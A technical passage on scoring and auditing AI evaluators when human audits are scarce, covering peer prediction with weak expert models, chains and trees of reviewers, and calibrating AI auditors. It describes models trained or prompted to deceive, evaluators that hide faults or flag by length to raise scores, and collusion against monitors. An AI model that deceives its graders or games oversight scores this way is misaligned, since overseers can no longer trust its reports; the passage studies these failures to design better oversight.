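The 308 cases aren't a random sample of the model's answers, because on four of the six benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions where graders had rejected every attempt by one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count therefore shows that most rejections were unjustified, but it can't show how often a wrong answer matched a wrong key. A principal who rechecks only disagreements has the same problem, because he misses any mistakes that the evaluator and auditor share. He can estimate how common those are by also rechecking a random share of the cases where the two agree.

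A second look, in which the evaluator can show the auditor what she missed, does not by itself solve the incentive problem, because the evaluator decides whether it happens. Suppose the evaluator is certain of one of the three-file faults. If the auditor contradicts a high report, she looks again with the evaluator's evidence, which raises the chance of a flag from 10% to 73%. The best high report is then 0.9, with an expected score of 0.91. By reporting 0, the evaluator avoids the second look and has an expected score of 1. Under the corrected quadratic score, revealing the fault scores higher only if the second look raises the chance of a flag above 80%, the auditor's usual rate for faulty changes.

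### Letting a weak model predict instead of judge

The strongest case for doing without a trusted auditor comes from Qiu and colleagues, who use a weak model without ever asking it which answer is right. Their method gives three roles to the models involved. The "source" is the model whose answer receives a score, the "target" is another model that answered the same question, and the "expert" is a third model, which may be much weaker. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is

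log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, it scores 0.92. If it misleads the expert and lowers the probability to 0.1, it scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pair of models and every expert and adds up the scores.

The program first gives the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, so that it can infer how the two are related. It then gives the expert the target's actual answer to the new question and records the probability the expert assigns to that text. Answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning rather than the final result. The method also defines a logarithmic score that would reward the expert for honest probabilities, but the experiments didn't use it, on the grounds that weak models tend not to deceive.

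The first theorem assumes that all the models, including the experts, share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. An honest source's average score is then the mutual information between its answer and the target's. As with the mutual-information methods described earlier, distorting an answer can't raise it, so no model gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score than honesty does.

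But some dishonest equilibria give exactly the same scores as honest reporting. If every model swapped "faulty" and "sound", and the expert knew it, no information would be lost and every score would stay the same. As with the error rates estimated from agreement, determining which answer means which requires information from outside the reports.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. Each model's prior is instead an independent draw from one population of priors, so the experts' beliefs are representative of the participants'. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no model can gain more than ε on average by lying, with probability 1 − δ. It is enough for the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

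[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

I₀ limits how strongly one model's answer can bear on another's, L₀ limits how far two priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, the number rises to about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may work in practice, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem doesn't explain why experiments with a handful of models succeed. It is also doubtful that a tiny expert and a much larger participant hold beliefs drawn from the same population.

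### What the experiments found

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be deceptive, using 50,000 false but convincing answers. They then generated new answers with four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers paired high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question, and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the scoring did not use the true answers.

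This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. The same training hardly changed a model that hadn't first learned to deceive, so the result is evidence that the method can undo deception, but not that it makes an honest model more accurate.

A second set of experiments tested whether scores could be used to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The participants were copies of one model, some instructed to answer honestly and others to deceive. AI judges rated the answers from 1 to 10, and did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. The peer scores became more reliable as the size gap grew, and worked even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often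 work out the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its prediction more.

The trend is uneven. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, an honest Qwen model with 7 billion parameters outscored its deceptive copy on 78.5% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert, it did so on only 44.3%, below the 50% expected by chance. The method did work in a more realistic test, on a model that had learned through ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people.

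For an audit, whether an answer is correct matters more than whether the model was trying to deceive, and the peer scores tracked correctness less well than deception. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and negative with experts of 3 and 7 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. Averages by subject also varied widely. The correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

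Shared mistakes may explain some of the weaker results. If the source and the target hold the same false belief, the source's answer helps the expert predict the target's, so the source earns a reward for the mistake. Copies of one model share many such beliefs. The scores still separated honest from deceptive answers in tests with participants from different model families, but this doesn't show that they would penalise an error that all the families made.

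The method also depends on who the other participants are. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a much weaker expert, but results were mixed when three of the four participants deceived. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems don't cover collusion, which includes the coordination described earlier on signals that take little effort to obtain.

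These experiments show that a weak model can provide a useful training signal even when its own verdicts are worthless. This is good news for a principal whose only auditors are much weaker than the evaluator. But the experiments compared peer scores only with the raw verdicts of weak AI judges, not with scores based on a few hundred verdicts from a trusted auditor, so they can't show whether peer scores are better than a small audit sample. The method also still uses some trusted answers. The best size of expert varies from case to case, so Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best.

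## Passing trust from a few human audits through AI auditors

Human audits are scarce and AI audits are cheap, so a principal may want to use a few human audits to justify trusting many AI audits. Human experts check a few hundred changes, their verdicts train or calibrate an AI auditor, and the AI auditor then scores any number of evaluators. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a small real case in which human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality test directories and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness, because most of its agreement figures compare AI judges with another AI's labels.

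### How informativeness multiplies

Suppose first that the AI auditor only learns to reproduce the human verdict, and makes some mistakes in doing so. The human flags a change with probability e0 + d₁y, where d₁ is her informativeness. Let f be the chance that the AI auditor flags a change she would pass, and let d₂ be how much more often it flags a change she would flag. If nothing else about the change affects its verdict, it flags the change with probability

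f + d₂(e0 + d₁y) = (f + d₂e0) + d₁d₂y.

The coefficient of y, d₁d₂, is the AI auditor's informativeness about the truth. Each further level multiplies it by that level's own informativeness, so three levels at 0.9 leave 0.73, and three at 0.7 leave 0.34. If all three levels have the error rates of the running example, the last auditor passes 44% of the faulty changes and flags 22% of the sound ones.

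The table shows how much this increases the stakes and the number of audits needed at the bottom of the chain. Stakes are the rewards needed at a fixed audit rate, as a multiple of those needed with a perfect auditor. The last column gives the number of audits needed to tell evaluator A, which finds 80% of faults, from evaluator B, which finds 60%.

| Chain | d | Stakes | Audits to tell A from B |
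|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect auditor | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| One level at 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2,000 |
| Two levels at 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 4,200 |
| Three levels at 0.7 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 8,800 |
| Three levels at 0.9 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 2,000 |

The last AI in the chain does these audits. Hiring people to do 8,800 of them would be too expensive, but an AI could check all 10,000 changes. If each level really added only independent noise, even a fairly long chain would be affordable.

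But a longer chain of judges can't recover information lost at an earlier level if each judge sees only what the one before passes on. Mason and Anand (2026) prove this in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*.

The product rule badly undervalues an AI auditor that reads the code itself. Suppose the human and the AI auditor both have the error rates of the running example, and their errors are independent given the truth. The AI auditor then flags 43% of the changes the human flags and 12% of those she passes. A principal who treated the human's verdicts as the truth would estimate the AI auditor's informativeness at 0.31, and multiplying by the human's 0.7 would give 0.22. The AI auditor's actual informativeness is 0.7. If the principal used these measured error rates to correct the evaluators' scores, any evaluator more than 47% sure of a fault would do best to report that it is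 certain. He therefore has to adjust the measured rates for the human's errors before using them.

When auditors share errors, the calculation underestimates informativeness. Suppose the human auditor overlooks faults that come with tidy tests, one AI auditor learns this habit from her verdicts, and a second AI learns it from the first. If neither AI adds mistakes of its own, informativeness stays at 0.7 after three levels instead of falling to 0.34. But the missed faults are all of one kind, so an evaluator can predict which faults the auditors will miss. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly warns that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they monitor.

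### A tree of reviewers

A chain of auditors can pass down the incentive to audit carefully without passing down verdicts. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a peer-grading scheme in which everyone examines the work directly and the levels pass on only the incentive to do so carefully.

The problem came from classes that used CrowdGrader, a peer-grading tool. In one class of 83, the share of students who gave top marks to everything they graded reached 60% by the 13th assignment. Across larger sets of assignments, this share was 24.3% before instructors could add their own grades and 11.3% where they did. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but the drop is large.

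Such direct checks become expensive as a class grows. In a worked example in which a review takes five minutes, each student needs a 50% chance of sharing a submission with the instructor. That means at least 13 submissions for a class of 100, and the number rises roughly in proportion to class size. (The 50% is high partly because unchecked reviews earn a reward for agreeing with classmates. With a constant reward instead, the same figures give 25%, which supports Gao and colleagues' case against mixing the two.)

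The solution is a tree with the instructor at the top, the submissions at the bottom and the students in between. Each student grades one submission in common with each student directly below, and nobody knows which submission is shared. The lower student loses marks according to the squared difference between the two students' grades for that submission.

If each reviewer checks ten changes, 10,000 code changes need 1,000 reviewers at the bottom level, 100 above them, and 10 above those. The human auditor checks 10 changes, one for each reviewer in the top group. Adding another level would allow ten times as many changes to be reviewed without adding to her work.

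The proof goes down the tree one level at a time. The human auditor reports the truth. The reviewers just below her are scored only against her reports, so honesty is their best strategy whatever anyone else does. Reviewers at the next level are then scored against honest reports, so honesty is best for them too, and so on to the bottom. Honest reporting is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, whereas a scheme that only compares peers always has an uninformative one as well. Reviewers just below the human auditor don't benefit from judging by length, because she ignores it, and so reviewers further down don't either.

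Reviewing also takes effort. If each participant reviews K items, the penalty for a reviewer caught cheating must be more than K times what cheating saves on one item. This is the audit-rate formula again, with an audit rate of 1/K.

A later paper by de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, shows why noise need not build up. A reviewer of k items chooses an error probability e, at a cost of f(e) per item. The superior errs with probability s, and a mismatch on their shared item costs the reviewer C. With yes-or-no answers, the reviewer's expected loss is

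k f(e) + C[e(1 − s) + (1 − e)s].

A small increase in e adds to the expected penalty at a rate of C(1 − 2s). If the superior errs equally often on faulty and sound changes, 1 − 2s is the superior's informativeness. The incentive therefore depends on the immediate superior alone, not on a product over all the levels above, because the superior has read the item too. A penalty of at least

k|f′(ε)|/(1 − 2ε)

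keeps every level's error probability below ε, for any ε under one half.

A penalty below this bound may let errors grow from level to level. Suppose reaching an error probability of e takes −ln e units of effort per item, and each reviewer has ten items. To keep errors below 10%, the penalty must be 125. Reviewers then do best with error rates of 8% at the top level, 9.5% at the second and 9.9% at the third, and the rate never passes 10% at lower levels. With a penalty of 67, the rates at the first five levels are 15%, 21%, 26%, 31% and 39%, and reviewers at the sixth do best not to read at all. A principal who tested only the top two levels might not notice that the penalty was too small.

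A superior's bias can spread to the reviewers below. For numerical grades, the expected penalty for a reviewer with bias b under a superior with bias B includes the term −2bB, so sharing the superior's bias lowers the penalty. If a superior is known to be half a point too generous, the reviewers at every level below do best to be half a point too generous as well. The proof for numerical grades assumes that superiors' biases average out to zero.

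The reviewers must also know their level. A reviewer that doesn't know its level has only a 0.9% chance of being directly under the human auditor, since there are 1,110 reviewers. If all the others give the same fixed answer without reading, its safest choice is to give that answer too. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that this uninformative equilibrium can appear once there are more than 2k reviewers. Telling each reviewer its level removes the equilibrium, and giving them much less information would not be enough.

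This condition may be hard to meet if the reviewers are copies of one model. The principal can write the level into each prompt, but training must also teach the model that the level matters. If the model learns to behave the same way at every level, more than 99% of its rewards come from agreeing with other copies, which puts it in the same position as a reviewer that doesn't know its level.

The plain penalty for a mismatch also fails when faults are rare, because an evaluator that passes everything then matches the auditor more often than one that works carefully. The principal would need to use the corrected score or the agreement-minus-chance score at every level of the tree. The reported classroom results all come from direct checks by instructors, so they don't test the tree.

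### Measuring each group against the one before

Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, object that the tree's evaluations are more accurate for some workers than for others, and that workers must be told their level. In their alternative, the principal measures the accuracy of each worker in a small first group using "gold" tasks, whose answers the principal knows. The first group's answers to other tasks then help measure a second group, whose answers help measure a third.

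With yes-or-no verdicts the calculation is short. Let u be the chance that an evaluator flags a faulty change, and v the chance that it flags a sound one. From the peer's error rates and the base rate, the principal works out the share of faulty changes among those the peer flagged (π₁) and among those it passed (π₀). The evaluator flags a share w₁ of the first set and w₀ of the second:

w₁ = π₁u + (1 − π₁)v

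w₀ = π₀u + (1 − π₀)v.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

u − v = (w₁ − w₀)/(π₁ − π₀).

The reward is β(u − v), where β is a constant and u − v is the evaluator's informativeness, d. If the peer has the error rates of the running example, π₁ is 0.47 and π₀ is 0.024. An evaluator that flags 42.9% of what the peer flagged and 11.7% of what it passed has a d of 0.3125/0.4465, or 0.7. Dividing by π₁ − π₀ removes the effect of the peer's mistakes, so a weaker peer doesn't lower the expected reward. Flagging at random earns zero on average, and reversing all of this evaluator's verdicts earns −0.7β. As with auditors, the principal can use even a peer that always lies, and has to exclude only peers whose answers carry no information.

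Goel and Faltings prove that honest work is a worker's best strategy whatever the other workers do, provided that β exceeds the cost of working through a batch divided by the worker's d. For an evaluator with a d of 0.7, β must exceed about 1.43 times that cost. This threshold stays the same no matter how few workers get gold tasks, whereas under direct audits the stakes must rise as audits become rarer.

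The theorem assumes that each worker shares very many tasks with its peer, that the principal knows the base rate, and that errors are independent given the truth. It also covers only "uniform" strategies, which treat every task in a batch alike. This includes workers that flag at random or reverse their answers, but not workers that decide based on length.

That exclusion matters a great deal because, without it, an evaluator that reads nothing can score higher than one that reads carefully. Suppose the peer reads 70% of the changes and, for the rest, flags the longest 17%. Its informativeness on gold tasks is 0.49, so it qualifies. If this peer is then used to measure an evaluator that flags the longest 17% of all changes without reading any, the formula gives that evaluator a d of 0.3/(0.4465 × 0.7), or 0.96, compared with 0.7 for a careful reader. Flagging by length scores higher than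 careful reading once the peer goes by length for about 24% of changes. The threshold is the same for the simple agreement-minus-chance score, so the gold tasks at the top don't change it.

In simulations, four successive groups had 5, 25, 125 and 625 workers. Each worker was equally likely to be honest, to answer without regard to the task, or to reverse its answers. On average, honest workers earned positive rewards, those who ignored the task earned about zero, and those who reversed their answers earned negative rewards. Thirty gold tasks, given only to the first five workers, were enough to start the sequence. However, the simulated errors were independent, so the simulations did not test the effect of shared habits. In a preliminary study, paid online workers spent more time on hard language questions and answered more accurately under the scheme.

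Thirty gold tasks would be far too few for code review, because only about three of the changes would be faulty. With 300 gold tasks, the standard error of a first-group evaluator's d is about 0.075. If that evaluator then serves as the peer for a second evaluator on 300 shared changes, the standard error of the second evaluator's d is about 0.18. Adding shared changes, which need no human audit, would reduce this error, but not below 0.075, because any error in the peer's measured accuracy carries over to every evaluator measured against it.

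### Where to spend the human audits

If all the evaluators report on the same changes, the principal can use each human verdict both to score every evaluator and to calibrate the AI auditor, so it hardly has to choose between the two. The choice matters when the evaluators work on different changes.

Suppose 20 evaluators each review their own 10,000 changes, and the principal still has only 300 human audits. If humans audit the evaluators directly, each evaluator gets 15 audits, a rate of 0.15%. With the human auditor's d of 0.7, the reward gap with a perfect auditor would have to be about 950 times the cost of reading one change. Fifteen audits are also too few to detect an evaluator that guesses, which takes about 100.

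Now suppose the human audits are used to calibrate an AI auditor, which also has a d of 0.7 and checks all 200,000 changes. The reward gap then needs to be only 1.4 times the cost of reading. The 10,000 AI audits of each batch contain as much information for telling A from B as about 4,500 perfect audits. Xu and colleagues would call this a spot check equivalence of roughly 0.45, and it requires no additional human work.

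*Causal Judge Evaluation* offers some evidence that this can work. It calibrates a cheap AI judge on a small trusted sample, then uses the judge to compare several set-ups of a language model. In a test with 4,961 chatbot prompts, five set-ups and trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked 99% of pairs of set-ups correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. About 90% of the remaining uncertainty came from the small calibration sample, so more AI verdicts would have helped little. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment did not test calibration against human judgments.

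All this depends on the AI auditor treating the evaluators alike. Suppose A and B each wrongly flag 900 of the 9,000 sound changes in a batch, and so does the AI auditor. If their errors are independent, B and the AI auditor will wrongly flag about 90 of the same changes. If they wrongly flag 216 of the same changes instead, B's agreement-minus-chance score rises to equal A's, although A finds a third more faults than B. Checking more changes with the same AI auditor would make the principal more confident in the wrong result.

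The principal can use human audits to check whether the AI auditor favours one evaluator, but ruling out a difference in bias this large would take about 2,100 of them, while comparing A and B directly takes about 2,000. An AI auditor therefore saves human audits on close comparisons only if the principal assumes, without checking, that it favours neither evaluator. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a ranking is right if the bias for every model is less than half the smallest gap between two models. The principal may have grounds to believe the bias is that small when the evaluators differ widely in quality, but the assumption is much riskier if one evaluator comes from the same model family as the AI auditor.

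Large failures are much easier to catch. *Causal Judge Evaluation* holds back a few trusted labels for each set-up and tests whether the calibrated scores are still right on average. Four of its five set-ups were ordinary, and the calibration, fitted on one of them, carried over to the other three. The fifth was deliberately unhelpful, and its calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. If single errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 13 labels are enough to detect that shift. A principal with 20 evaluators could therefore use 100 audits for calibration and 10 to check each evaluator, which would expose the worst failures but not small favours.

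Human time is better spent auditing evaluators directly when there are only a few of them, when they differ only slightly, or when an evaluator trains on the scores and so has thousands of chances to learn the AI auditor's tendencies. It is better spent calibrating an AI auditor when many evaluators do separate work, rewards are capped at a low level, and the principal mainly needs to tell careful evaluators from careless ones.

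*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that choosing among AI judges, fitting the calibration and validating the result all draw on the same human audits, so 300 audits may leave only 100 for each. One way to use fewer audits is to skip choosing among the judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that calibrating a whole panel usually works better than first dropping the less accurate judges. *DIAL* (2026) combined 21 AI judges with a few human comparisons of chatbot answers, and got good estimates where the human comparisons alone were often too few to give any finite estimate.

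The human audits must also measure both of the AI auditor's error rates, one on faulty changes and one on sound changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works out how best to divide the audits between the two when estimating an overall rate. In the running example, the best split of 300 perfect human audits is about 40 faulty changes and 260 sound ones. A random sample contains about 30 and 270, which is nearly as good, and it doesn't require the principal to know in advance which changes are faulty.

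An AI auditor's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which of its verdicts people should check. Mason and Anand tested four families of open models on factual questions and found that stated confidence was higher for fabricated answers than for correct ones. Uncertainty over the model's next word was a better guide, beating signals taken from the text by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points when 10% to 30% of answers could be checked. A principal who picks audits this way still needs some random ones to catch errors that show no sign of uncertainty.
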